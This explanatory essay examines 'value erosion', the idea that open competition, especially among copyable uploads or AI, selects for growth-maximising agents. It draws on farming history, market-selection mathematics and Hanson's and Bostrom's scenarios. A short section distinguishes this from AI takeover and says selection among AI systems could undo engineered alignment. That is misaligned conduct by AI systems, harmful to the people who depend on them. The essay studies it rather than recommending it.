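# Competition under permissive rules and the erosion of human values

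## The claim that open competition wears away human values

Value erosion is a lasting loss of what people care about, caused by competitive pressure rather than anyone's choice. The term is used in research on AI governance and the long-term future, though the idea is mostly economic. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), gave the idea its modern form. Both asked what happens when many independent agents compete for resources over a very long time, with nobody in charge of the outcome. If those agents can copy and redesign themselves, competition seems to favour the ones that put everything into growth. Friendship, art, leisure and perhaps conscious experience would then last only as long as they helped agents compete.

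Under bad laws, or none, such an outcome would surprise nobody. The harder case is a society whose basic laws look good. A permissive rule framework is a social order that forbids force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and otherwise leaves agents free to pursue any aim. It consists of ground rules, meaning rules that one can state without reference to who should win or what the result should be. "Do not take what belongs to someone else" is a ground rule. "Humans must always own at least half of all wealth" is not, because it names a result.

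People favour permissive frameworks partly because no planner knows enough to choose everyone's ends, an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Planners know even less about the distant future. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, grants that choosing a future would take a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and leaves open whether anyone could ever have it. Neither was defending laissez-faire, but their points about knowledge apply here too. People also favour permissive frameworks because of the historical record. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count non-coercive competition as a major force for human progress,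 because firms drive down costs and rivalry in science and culture tends to favour ideas that are true or useful.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case against trusting a permissive framework with the long run goes like this:

1. Agents differ in what they value.
2. Agents pass their values on, at least roughly, to their copies and successors.
3. Some values lead the agents that hold them to grow faster than others do.
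4. The rules permit any peaceful aim, including growth for its own sake.
5. So, given enough time, the faster-growing values come to hold most of the resources.

Suppose two software minds have equal savings. One spends part of its income on concerts and old friends, while the other spends all of its income on making copies of itself and finding them work. If nothing else changes, the second mind and its copies will end up owning nearly everything, even though nobody steals, lies or breaks a contract. This is selection, a change in a population's make-up that happens because some heritable variants grow or spread faster than others.

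The premise that agents differ is easy to grant. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would become uploads (working software emulations of their brains that can be copied like any program) if they could, make many copies of themselves, and happily give up leisure to spread further. A few such people at the start are enough for the argument. Inheritance of values seems unreliable among humans, whose children often disagree with them, but much more reliable among programs. However, exact copying would preserve a music lover's values as faithfully as a miser's.

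The argument depends mostly on the claim that some values lead to faster growth. A patient music lover might save just as much as the miser for as long as competition lasts, in which case their different values would not affect growth. The dispute probably depends mainly on whether agents with other aims can do this. The remaining premise, about the rules, makes the argument a particular challenge to liberal societies, because a framework that forbids only force, theft and fraud permits an agent to devote itself entirely to expansion.

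### Evolutionary futures and the spread of farming

Assadi, who wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the result of such a process an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors moves the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Assadi deliberately leaves open whether such a future is good or bad. To qualify, the world must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they could. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not count, because the parties could have bargained their way to it. A future that people chose can still include competition, such as firms competing for customers, as long as someone set up that competition on purpose.

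That last condition is awkward for permissive frameworks. A society may well adopt one on purpose, and so choose the competition, but it seems fairest to say that it has not chosen anything about where the competition leads.

Assadi describes two ways competition could fix the outcome permanently. If technology eventually stops changing, whichever practices are advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the actors themselves want, so that even if they later get the chance to stop and choose, they will be the wrong people to do so from today's point of view. An evolutionary future counts as value erosion only if it falls well short of what was possible. Assadi thinks this is plausible because how well something spreads and how good it is are different properties, and it would be odd if they matched perfectly, but leaves the question of how bad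 such a future would be to others.

Assadi's main historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake because nobody decided to make it.

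Recent archaeology supports the claim that foragers did not simply choose farming, at least in Europe, where farming spread mainly because farming populations expanded. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated farmers and foragers moving, mating and learning from each other across the continent, and compared the results with the speed of farming's advance (about a kilometre a year) and the ancestry of 618 Neolithic individuals. If many foragers had converted, their genes would have stayed common among later farmers, but the ancient DNA shows that early-farmer ancestry prevailed. In the simulation that best matched the evidence, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year.

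It is less clear how inevitable this was. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, adapted ecologists' equations for competing species and fitted them to radiocarbon dates from eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. They estimate that foragers outnumbered farmers by roughly seven to one at the start of the interaction in all three places. But the equations also allow the two groups to coexist. In one set of runs, where contact caused equal losses on both sides, foragers died out if their own population grew by less than about 1.5% a year and persisted beside the farmers if it grew faster. The three historical fits cannot show whether coexistence was possible, because the researchers considered only outcomes in which farmers alone survive. In Denmark, the frontier of farming stayed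 in place for more than a thousand years before it advanced.

The evidence on health mostly supports Assadi, with exceptions. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining stature in 14 analyses, covering populations in the Americas, Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. The paper also notes regions where people stayed the same height or grew taller. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the contrast between foragers and farmers was weak in many places. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth among early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

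Farming is a good example of competition remaking human life in a way that most of those affected would probably have refused. It is weaker evidence about permissive frameworks, because nobody enforced the foragers' right to their hunting grounds or stopped the farmers from fighting for them. A ban on force might have left more foragers in place, though still as a shrinking share of humanity. The recovery in stature also suggests that the physical harm, at least, did not last.

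### Why AI sharpens the worry

Over the last two centuries, people became richer, healthier and freer while economic and military competition continued, which seems to contradict the claim. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter on AI governance, answers that this happened because industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and because knowledge economies did especially well with educated, free workers. States that wanted wealth and power therefore needed educated, free citizens and their support. If AI replaces human labour more than it complements it, and governments can manage without popular support, competition could stop benefiting people or begin to harm them. This explanation is plausible, but it is one reading of a complicated history, and Dafoe says that the mechanisms need much more study.

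Assadi adds two reasons why the present may be a poor guide to the future. First, income per head is far above subsistence, which lets societies keep practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. But income cannot rise forever if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, and population growth may one day use up the surplus. Second, technology has changed so quickly that no set of institutions has had time to become dominant before conditions shifted. If change slowed, selection would have more time to produce that result.

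Digital minds would speed up this process. Human couples can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. Bostrom estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less, because each copy starts as an adult. Redesigning them would also be cheap. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve more focus and commitment to their jobs, and perhaps more joy in work or more fear of doing it badly, depending on which the market favored.

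Labour would also no longer have to be human. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people gradually and voluntarily handing tasks in government, culture and the economy to AI systems that do them better, until humans have little influence left. They think competition might cause this whether or not it leaves people better off.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formally examines how natural selection can undermine both AI systems' alignment with human interests and the human behaviour that sustains it. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), mutually beneficial relations between humans and AI end sooner under selection among AI variants than with a fixed population of variants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the starting point, arguing that humans select AI for usefulness, which breeds servility rather than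 a drive to compete.

### How it differs from extinction, takeover and disobedience

Most writing about catastrophic risk imagines a sudden end. Bostrom contrasts a world that ends with a bang, through an engineered plague or a nuclear war, with one that ends in a whimper while its economy and technology keep advancing. Agents who still enjoy things for their own sake might survive in the same numbers but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Bostrom would still call that a disaster because of what the rest could have been used for. The line between this outcome and extinction is slightly blurred, since failures of coordination also underlie nuclear and pandemic risk. Assadi therefore uses the term "evolutionary future" only for the uncontrolled competition that continues if humanity does not go extinct first.

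Value erosion also does not require an AI takeover, in which some system or group of systems overpowers humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat takeover as a separate challenge. Dafoe points to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world where evolved machine agents have displaced biological humans economically. He remarks that in this scenario there was no discrete event at which superintelligence took over.

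This problem differs from ordinary AI misalignment, where a system fails to do what its owner wants, because it could arise even if every AI were perfectly obedient. If one owner orders an AI to expand the business at any cost and it does, rival owners face pressure to give the same order. Dafoe calls such dangers structural, as opposed to accidents and misuse, and offers the combustion engine as a precedent. It led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to name a person whose better behaviour would have prevented them. Making each AI system safe for its owner would therefore leave the problem largely unsolved. Competition, however, could undo alignment that engineers had achieved, through selection among AI systems.

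### From alien colonists to AI governance

Hanson's 1998 paper predicted how advanced alien civilisations would behave by considering competition among colonists. Astronomers had instead guessed at what such civilisations would want, and some had imagined peaceful societies that had outgrown expansion. Hanson argued that if colonists' values vary or change enough, colonies are free to act on them, and nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed places, then the colonists at the frontier will be those whose behaviour keeps them there, whatever the founders were like. Those assumptions are looser than a permissive framework, which protects property once someone has it. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argued that how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era will decide which "personalities" prevail among them.

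In 2004 Bostrom illustrated the argument with two scenarios, one in which consciousness disappears and another in which only drudgery remains, and classed such outcomes as existential risks. Assadi credits Dafoe with later coining the term "value erosion", and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite unpublished notes of Dafoe's from 2019 under that title. In print, Dafoe generalised from AI races. Developers in a close race cut corners on safety, and the same pressure applies to any other value that reduces performance. Dafoe's present-day candidates for such values are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. By 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse had listed value erosion among the challenges of a period of explosive AI-driven growth.

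The claim's meaning has shifted somewhat over time. Hanson and Bostrom mostly had in mind agents of one kind replacing agents of another, as in the five steps above. In Dafoe's version, decision makers may stay in place but sacrifice what they care about to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress people who willingly delegate. Evidence for one of these processes is not necessarily evidence for the others.

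Bostrom writes that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen". It argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution and history can be trusted to keep producing minds, knowledge and rising welfare because they have done so until now. One objection is that our past success cannot show that success was likely. If life on 99.9% of the planets where it arose had died out before anyone could wonder about it, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success, as we do. And even if progress up to now was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last. Bostrom sees no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that the default course leads somewhere bad, and recommends agnosticism.

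## How differences in growth change which values hold the wealth

Selection among values needs variation, heredity and differences in growth. How long it takes depends on how large those differences are and how long they last.

### The share equation

Suppose two groups own everything between them. The first group's wealth grows at rate a and the second's at rate b. If x is the first group's share of the total, then:

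dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − b)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the share changes. Only the gap between the growth rates appears on the right, so a given gap shifts the shares at the same speed whether both groups are growing quickly or slowly. The term x(1 − x) is close to zero when one group owns nearly everything and largest when each owns half. The share held by a new kind of agent therefore rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears 100%. The ratio of the two groups' wealth is easier to use in calculations and grows exponentially at the rate a − b.

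In a simple example, agents who start with 1% of all wealth reinvest everything and grow their wealth 5% a year. Everyone else earns the same return but spends one percentage point of it each year on things they value, so their wealth grows 4%. The ratio of the reinvestors' wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises 1% a year with continuous compounding. The two groups hold equal shares once the ratio has risen 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/0.01, or about 460, years.

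| Year | Reinvestors' share of wealth | Second group's wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 200 | 7% | 3,000 |
| 460 | 50% | about 100 million |
| 700 | 92% | 1.4 trillion |
| 920 | 99% | about 10 quadrillion |

If both growth rates were 100 times higher, as they might be in an economy of software minds, the gap between them would also be 100 times larger, and the shares would be equal after 4.6 years. If everyone grew much faster but the gap stayed at one percentage point a year, the shares would still take 460 years to become equal.

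The example assumes that the second group's spending grows in proportion to its wealth, so by year 460 it spends about a hundred million times as much on concerts and old friends as it did at the start. A group whose wants had a fixed cost would keep much more of its share of the wealth. If the second group spent a fixed amount each year, equal to 1% of its original wealth, the reinvestors' share would rise from 1% to about 1.25% and stay there.

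The example also assumes that heirs always keep the values of those they inherit from. Suppose instead that half a percent of the reinvestors' wealth passes each year to heirs who would rather live like the second group. The reinvestors' share then stops rising at one half, and if one percent or more passes this way, they never spread. Such losses may partly explain why the descendants of misers do not own most of the world's wealth. Heirs can also change in the other direction. Bostrom uses the term eudaemonic agents for those that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even when this makes them less efficient. He points out that if some of their offspring occasionally took up growth for its own sake, at least as many agents would have to convert back to make up the loss. Digital agents might be able to freeze their values, which would prevent changes in both directions.

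Biologists know the share equation as the two-type case of the replicator equation. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), the economists Blume and Easley complain that their colleagues often use the replicator equation to model how people learn from each other, perhaps "simply because it is there". For wealth that compounds, the equation follows from arithmetic alone. But people also pick up values from neighbours, teachers and celebrities, so a value can spread even while the people who hold it get relatively poorer.

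### Two ways to be outcompeted

In the table, the second group's share of the world's wealth falls to almost nothing, even though the group becomes extremely rich. Bostrom contrasts this with the usual outcome in biology, where the winning type gradually takes what the losing type held until the losing type dies out.

Whether the group losing share ends up rich or extinct depends largely on whether total wealth can keep growing. An economy seems very unlikely to grow ten-quadrillionfold on a fixed stock of matter and energy. Once the total stops growing, the share equation still holds for as long as the gap lasts, but a falling share means falling wealth. With a growth gap of one percentage point and the reinvestors owning nearly everything, the second group's holdings would halve about every 70 years and eventually no longer cover the cost of staying alive.

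Bostrom considers even a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents a disaster because of the lost opportunity. He compares fitness-maximising agents, which devote all their resources to growth and copying, to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever with such powerful neighbours. If he is right, their shrinking share would be a step towards extinction.

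The argument about lost opportunities depends on what would have happened otherwise. Reinvestors who create wealth that nobody else would have created have not taken it from anyone, and Bostrom accepts this. He describes the goal as maximising the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, or at least keeping them above zero. He says agents with no inner life, such as non-sentient robots that own property, could help with that even while reducing the eudaemonic fraction. By this standard, year 460 in the table could be very good for the second group. Bostrom's case is strong where resources are fixed, since whatever one group holds the other does not, but much weaker while growth comes mostly from better technology.

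### What a market selects for

The worked example simply stipulates which group grows faster. Economists have tried to derive it.

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, model a Malthusian population, which grows until the environment can support no more people. In equilibrium everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow. Such people act as if they gave every future generation the same weight as their own. They follow the golden rule of saving, the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). Selection in this model does not produce people who save everything, because saving beyond the golden rule would leave every generation with less to consume. Harsh environments favour a stronger taste for work and saving, and have sparse populations with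 a lot of capital per head.

Actual behaviour fits the model poorly. Collins notes that savings rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule rate, while some Asian countries come closer to or perhaps exceed it. Either selection has not caught up with modern conditions or the model leaves out something important, such as risks that hit everyone at once.

Sexual reproduction also affects how patient people evolve to be. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated that natural selection should lead people to discount benefits by about half per generation, or 2% a year, essentially because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. He also predicted that young adults would be more impatient than their elders. A copied mind shares everything with its copy, so the reason for halving disappears. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, concluded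 that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should eventually win, and forecast a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability).

The most precise results concern financial markets. In the models that Blume and Easley survey, traders live forever and differ in three respects. Each has a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, which measures how much the trader values the next period's consumption relative to today's. Each has beliefs about how likely various events are. And each has a payoff function, which describes how much satisfaction a given amount of consumption brings. A trader's survival index is

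s = log β − I

where I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. To compute it, take the logarithm of the true probability of each event divided by the believed probability, and average over events using the true probabilities. The result is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, in the sense that the trader's consumption tends to zero.

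A trader can make up for inaccurate beliefs by being more patient. For example, one with a discount factor of 0.96 who thinks that a fair coin lands heads 57% of the time has almost the same index as one with a discount factor of 0.95 who knows that the coin is fair. If both knew it was fair, the more patient trader's wealth would grow by about 1% per period relative to the other's, as in the worked example.

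The index does not include payoff functions, which is good news for most human values. A music lover who is as patient and as well informed as a miser has the same index, so the market does not favour either of them. For one common type of payoff function, *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* similarly finds that traders whose discount factor is below the highest end up with no stock, while those who share the highest can divide it in any proportion. The values at risk are those that show up as impatience, and perhaps those that depend on believing something false.

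The result depends on several assumptions:

- Markets are complete, so that traders can insure against or bet on every possible event.
- Total wealth stays between fixed upper and lower limits.
- Traders maximise expected utility, discount the future at a constant rate, and value a first scrap of consumption so highly that none would choose to go without.
- No trader treats a possible event as impossible.
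- For the simple index above, events are independent draws from unchanging odds.

*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the conclusion can fail when markets are incomplete. Overoptimistic traders may bid up an asset's price so far that well-informed traders sensibly choose to consume more and save less. The informed traders then vanish because they save so little.

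Growth matters more for the question of values. Blume and Easley find that if total wealth grows at a steady rate g and traders have payoff functions of a standard form, each trader's index gains an extra term, δ × g. δ is higher for traders whose satisfaction from extra consumption falls more slowly as they consume more. A trader with δ = 0 gets equal satisfaction from every doubling of consumption, while one with δ = −1 gets half as much from each doubling as from the one before. With growth of 3% a year, the second trader's index is three points lower, about three times the handicap of misjudging the coin. Traders with a low δ prefer to spend early because extra wealth will add little to their satisfaction once they are richer. A growing economy therefore favours agents whose wants expand with their means, unless agents with modest wants leave the surplus invested anyway.

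The simple result may also not apply to a population of copied minds. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) shows that with very many tiny traders, the shape of their payoff functions matters even though total consumption is bounded, because any one trader's consumption can still grow without limit relative to its starting level.

These models also leave out work and reproduction. A trader's income does not depend on how it chooses to live, so a mind that insists on doing its own arithmetic earns no less than one that hires a specialist. In the basic model, even a lower income would not make a patient trader vanish, but it could easily be fatal where agents have to earn the cost of running each copy of themselves. Selection also does not always favour whatever serves an agent's aims best. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected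 value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following other rules have a chance of lasting forever. Money paid out to owners cannot cover a later run of losses. This is a small-scale example of value erosion, because after long enough nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not do the best they could for their owners.

Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, took Blume and Easley's work to suggest that our descendants "will be Bayesians who do not discount future consumption". That goes somewhat beyond their theorem, which shows that the market favours the most patient traders already in it. For discounting to disappear entirely, ever more patient agents would have to keep appearing.

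### Descendants who want more descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. Evolution roughly favours creatures that do whatever produces the most descendants in the long run, but so far it has given humans a mess of poorly understood habits and desires, such as wanting sex, status and the company of children. Hanson expects this to change because environments vary. An inherited taste can stop leading to more descendants when circumstances change, whereas a creature that understands its goal in general terms can work out what to do.

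Hanson thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish those who break their norms, selection favours people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who gain influence over that government. The rules change people's tactics without changing the underlying goal. He gives altruism as an example of what could be lost. Someone who builds a useful bridge, but has fewer descendants in the long run as a result, helps civilisation now but makes such acts rarer later.

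The only escape he sees is to stop or nearly stop evolution, which would require a strong civilisation-wide government and might lead to slow decay. He does not think escaping is worth these drawbacks. In a later addition, he allows that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also maximise other things people want, though he thinks such an equilibrium could be hard to maintain.

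One commenter on the essay noted that even in biology the number of descendants is the wrong measure, since helping a sibling's children also spreads one's genes, and that the right measure for digital agents would depend on how they reproduce. This seems to change the prediction's wording more than its substance. Another commenter imagined a group obsessed with having descendants but bad at it, competing with a capable group that cares only moderately. The capable group takes over, and the average desire for descendants falls. That is a fair point about the short run, but selection would continue inside the capable group, where members with a stronger desire would presumably gain.

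Two other objections seem harder to answer. One commenter suggested that most future agents might care about copying themselves while most territory belonged to agents that cared about holding it, much as states own more than any family does. The share equation concerns wealth, and many poor copies need not own much of it. The second objection is that agents built by someone else might have no interest in reproducing. A factory can make millions of machines that have no drive to reproduce, because the buyers decide whether more are made, and selection then works on whatever the buyers prefer.

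Hanson's prediction of one abstract value is also in some tension with the market models. In Blume and Easley's basic market, a patient music lover survives and still loves music. Hanson himself says that selection only requires values that lead to roughly the same behaviour as wanting descendants would, in the environments where the selection took place. His prediction therefore depends on environments varying so much that every other set of values eventually leads to worse choices. That may be true over millions of years, but his essay gives no model or timescale.

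Some readers did not mind the prediction. They pointed out that natural selection produced the instincts we are fond of as well as the ones we regret.

### Why the present looks different

Very few people now try to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom observes that a man with that aim would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, and a woman would donate eggs. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited desires no longer match what spreads genes. If technology and society stopped changing, he expects that people would evolve a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might spread a preference for large families sooner, through groups that hold it and teach it to their children. The Hutterites, a communal Protestant group, already grow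 much faster than their neighbours.

People can afford habits that do nothing for growth in large part because fertility is also low. Income per head rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) put population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth over the preceding three decades at about 3% a year. At those rates, average income doubles roughly every 35 years. Malthus expected people to multiply until they were poor again, and he might have been right if people had wanted as many children as they could feed.

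Technology has also changed too quickly for selection to finish, as Assadi argues. By the share equation, a group that held 1% of wealth when industrialisation began, some 250 years ago, and has grown one percentage point a year faster than the rest since then would hold only about 11% now. Few advantages last that long. Habits that helped a group build wealth in an age of small farms may have been useless in an age of factories and harmful in an age of software. Whenever the faster-growing group becomes the slower-growing one, its share starts to fall.

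Hanson has more recently argued that selection among cultures has also weakened in other ways. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he says that the world of the 1700s had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that poverty, war and famine kept each of them close to practices that worked. Since then they have largely merged into one world culture that is rich, comfortable and quick to change. This leaves less variation for selection to act on, and children inherit less of their parents' way of life. *Staying Like Foragers* connects this to a drift back towards the habits of hunter-gatherers, including more, and more varied, music and dance. If that is right, much of what people now enjoy about modern life exists because competition between cultures has been weak. These are very broad claims about history, though, and it is hard to see how to test them properly. Some deliberate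 choices have also lasted through much stronger competition. Assadi mentions political constitutions and features of the world religions that have endured without any obvious competitive advantage.

The conditions that hold selection back could disappear quickly if minds became software. Bostrom argues that if a government guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely, it would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. A population that doubled every week would be more than a quadrillion times larger after a year. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford to make another copy.

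## Which human traits would survive when minds can be copied and redesigned

The fall in income would start with individual decisions about copying. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which would depend mainly on whether its wages covered some minimum standard of living.

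If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and still be glad to exist while it repays the loan. Later copies can do the same. Hanson concludes that lawyers' pay would soon fall to about the lowest wage that any one of these uploads would accept, as long as there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Uploads could also enter other professions by borrowing to pay for retraining.

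### Wages close to the cost of hardware

Hanson later described to Gizmodo where wages would settle. In symbols, the wage for a given type of job would be about

w = h + T/n + p

where h is the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one mind, T is the cost of training one worker for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that type of job. If training a lawyer costs $200,000 and a million copies then practise law, training adds only 20 cents to what each copy has to earn over its career. Talent would not raise pay much either, since a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one.

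*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts an economy run by uploads, or "ems". It roughly estimates that almost all wages would be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities once copies of about 1,000 people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. The book's main passage on wages, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes for Econlib, assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves to fill any new job, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

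Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AI that could replace human labour in every kind of work), so the argument does not really depend on uploads. If production also needs something scarce that investment cannot quickly expand, such as land, each additional worker, human or AI, adds less to output. Human wages could then fall below what a person needs to live.

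Unlimited copying of minds would bankrupt a guaranteed income scheme, and settling space would not prevent this. Bostrom points out that even if civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, while an unrestricted population can grow exponentially. Between years 100 and 200 of an expansion at constant speed, the volume of space reached would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

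### Who gets copied

Hanson expects upload wages to keep falling even if most uploads at first refuse to make copies that would live poorly. Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for a bare living, but the copies that fill the labour market would come from those few, so he expects the reluctance to disappear. Wages would then fall until any further cut made workers so much less productive that they could not cover even their reduced costs.

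Lenders would speed up this selection, which would not have to wait for blind variation the way biological selection does. To get their money back, they would look for capable people with what Hanson calls the most extreme and pliable values, those who were glad to be alive even when life was hard.

Hanson expects competition among uploads to favor those who get the highest long-run financial return for their line of copies, rather than simply those who want more copies. Uploads who copied themselves recklessly because they liked the company would become numerous for a while and then lose out. The winners might still invest in leisure, according to Hanson, and would give up only the "frills", meaning consumption that does not pay for itself in later productivity.

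Hanson applies the same test to attitudes towards death and children. A copy might earn a fortune but would probably go broke and lose its hardware. People who thought of that loss as dying would turn the venture down, while those who thought of it as forgetting a drunken party would accept and, in the long run, prevail. The wish to raise children might be the hardest to change, but Hanson thinks children would be a poor investment when experienced adults could be copied.

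### Whether such lives would be good

Hanson does not think any of this makes the future bad. The uploads in *The Age of Em* are poor only in the sense that they earn little more than they cost to run. They need not be hungry, ill or in pain, and they spend their free time in beautiful, comfortable virtual worlds. They work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Nearly all of them are copies of the most productive people, so on average they are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

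Hanson expects uploads to keep most of what we would recognise as human. They would keep the major human capacities, because brains would be too complex for engineers to change much, but would be less inclined towards art, sex and parenting. They would also care less about travel and variety and more about honour, religion and hard work. He expects the features that support social life, and those that humans share with most other mammals, to last longest. He thinks this world does well by the standards people usually apply to distant futures, which are how warm and moral the inhabitants are. In his view it also does well on the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier.

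The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was not persuaded, and predicts that owners would have uploads "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson quotes this passage in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* and replies that Alexander seems unable to see people who are focused on their work as human or as having moral value. This is a fair answer to the claim that absorbed workers have worthless lives, but it does not address the prediction that their minds would be cut down further.

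Caplan raised two other objections in a critique for Econlib (2016). Hanson argues that employers today hardly ever use pain to motivate skilled workers, which suggests that it does not work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked hard because they feared execution. Caplan also objects that in *The Age of Em*, Hanson often reasons that uploads would behave as humans do, while saying that only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans would be copied. He asks why employers would not pick the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

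In a society with permissive rules, the choice of who gets copied seems more troubling than the risk of pain. If the law treated uploads as people, a ban on force would make it illegal to torture workers, but it would not stop employers from hiring, or lenders from funding, copies of people who are perfectly happy with no personal life.

Repeatedly copying the uploads, or ems, who are most content with long hours and low pay will produce contented workers almost regardless of what else their lives contain. This affects how much weight to give Hanson's claim that being an em seems good to most ems. On the utilitarian test, their contentment is good however it came about, but it is much weaker evidence of a good life for anyone who thinks that such a life also needs friendship, art or children.

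### Minds that hire out their functions

Bostrom's two scenarios go further than Hanson's forecast. The one he calls the Mindless Outsourcers also begins with uploads copying themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can isolate parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which puts pressure on everyone to standardise. Several standards may coexist, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

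Uploads then start buying abilities instead of having them. An upload that needs to do its accounts can rent time from an arithmetic company instead of knowing arithmetic. It can also rent a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to read its goals and manage its assets. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient, and over time the uploads that buy these services outcompete them.

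The end result might be a rich, technologically advanced society, with structures more intricate than anything that exists now, in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which are complex and can outlive their founders, but which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He objects to this outcome because the machines would have no welfare of their own, so all the wealth would benefit nobody. He does not object to minds running on silicon.

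This scenario assumes that a mind divided into standard parts would outperform one that is roughly human in scope. That might be wrong, because a mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to match it, and both may need an executive built to match them. Keeping all three together in something like a person could then be the most efficient design. Economists have long asked a similar question about firms, which do some things in-house because arranging to buy them would cost more, and Bostrom cites that literature as relevant background. He sees no compelling reason to be confident that human-like minds would still be the best design once engineers could copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them. That seems right, though it supports only uncertainty about the outcome, as he recognizes.

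In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes the opposite, that brains would remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise them beyond a limited set of adjustments. In his 1994 article he says that once people can merge copies or split off partial minds, the age of uploads will be over and much of his analysis may no longer apply. Hanson's cheerful forecast mostly describes a period when minds can be copied but not redesigned, and Bostrom's bleak one describes what might come after, so the two don't directly conflict. Hanson estimates that the first period could be short, perhaps a year or two by the calendar, though uploads running at high speed would experience it as much longer.

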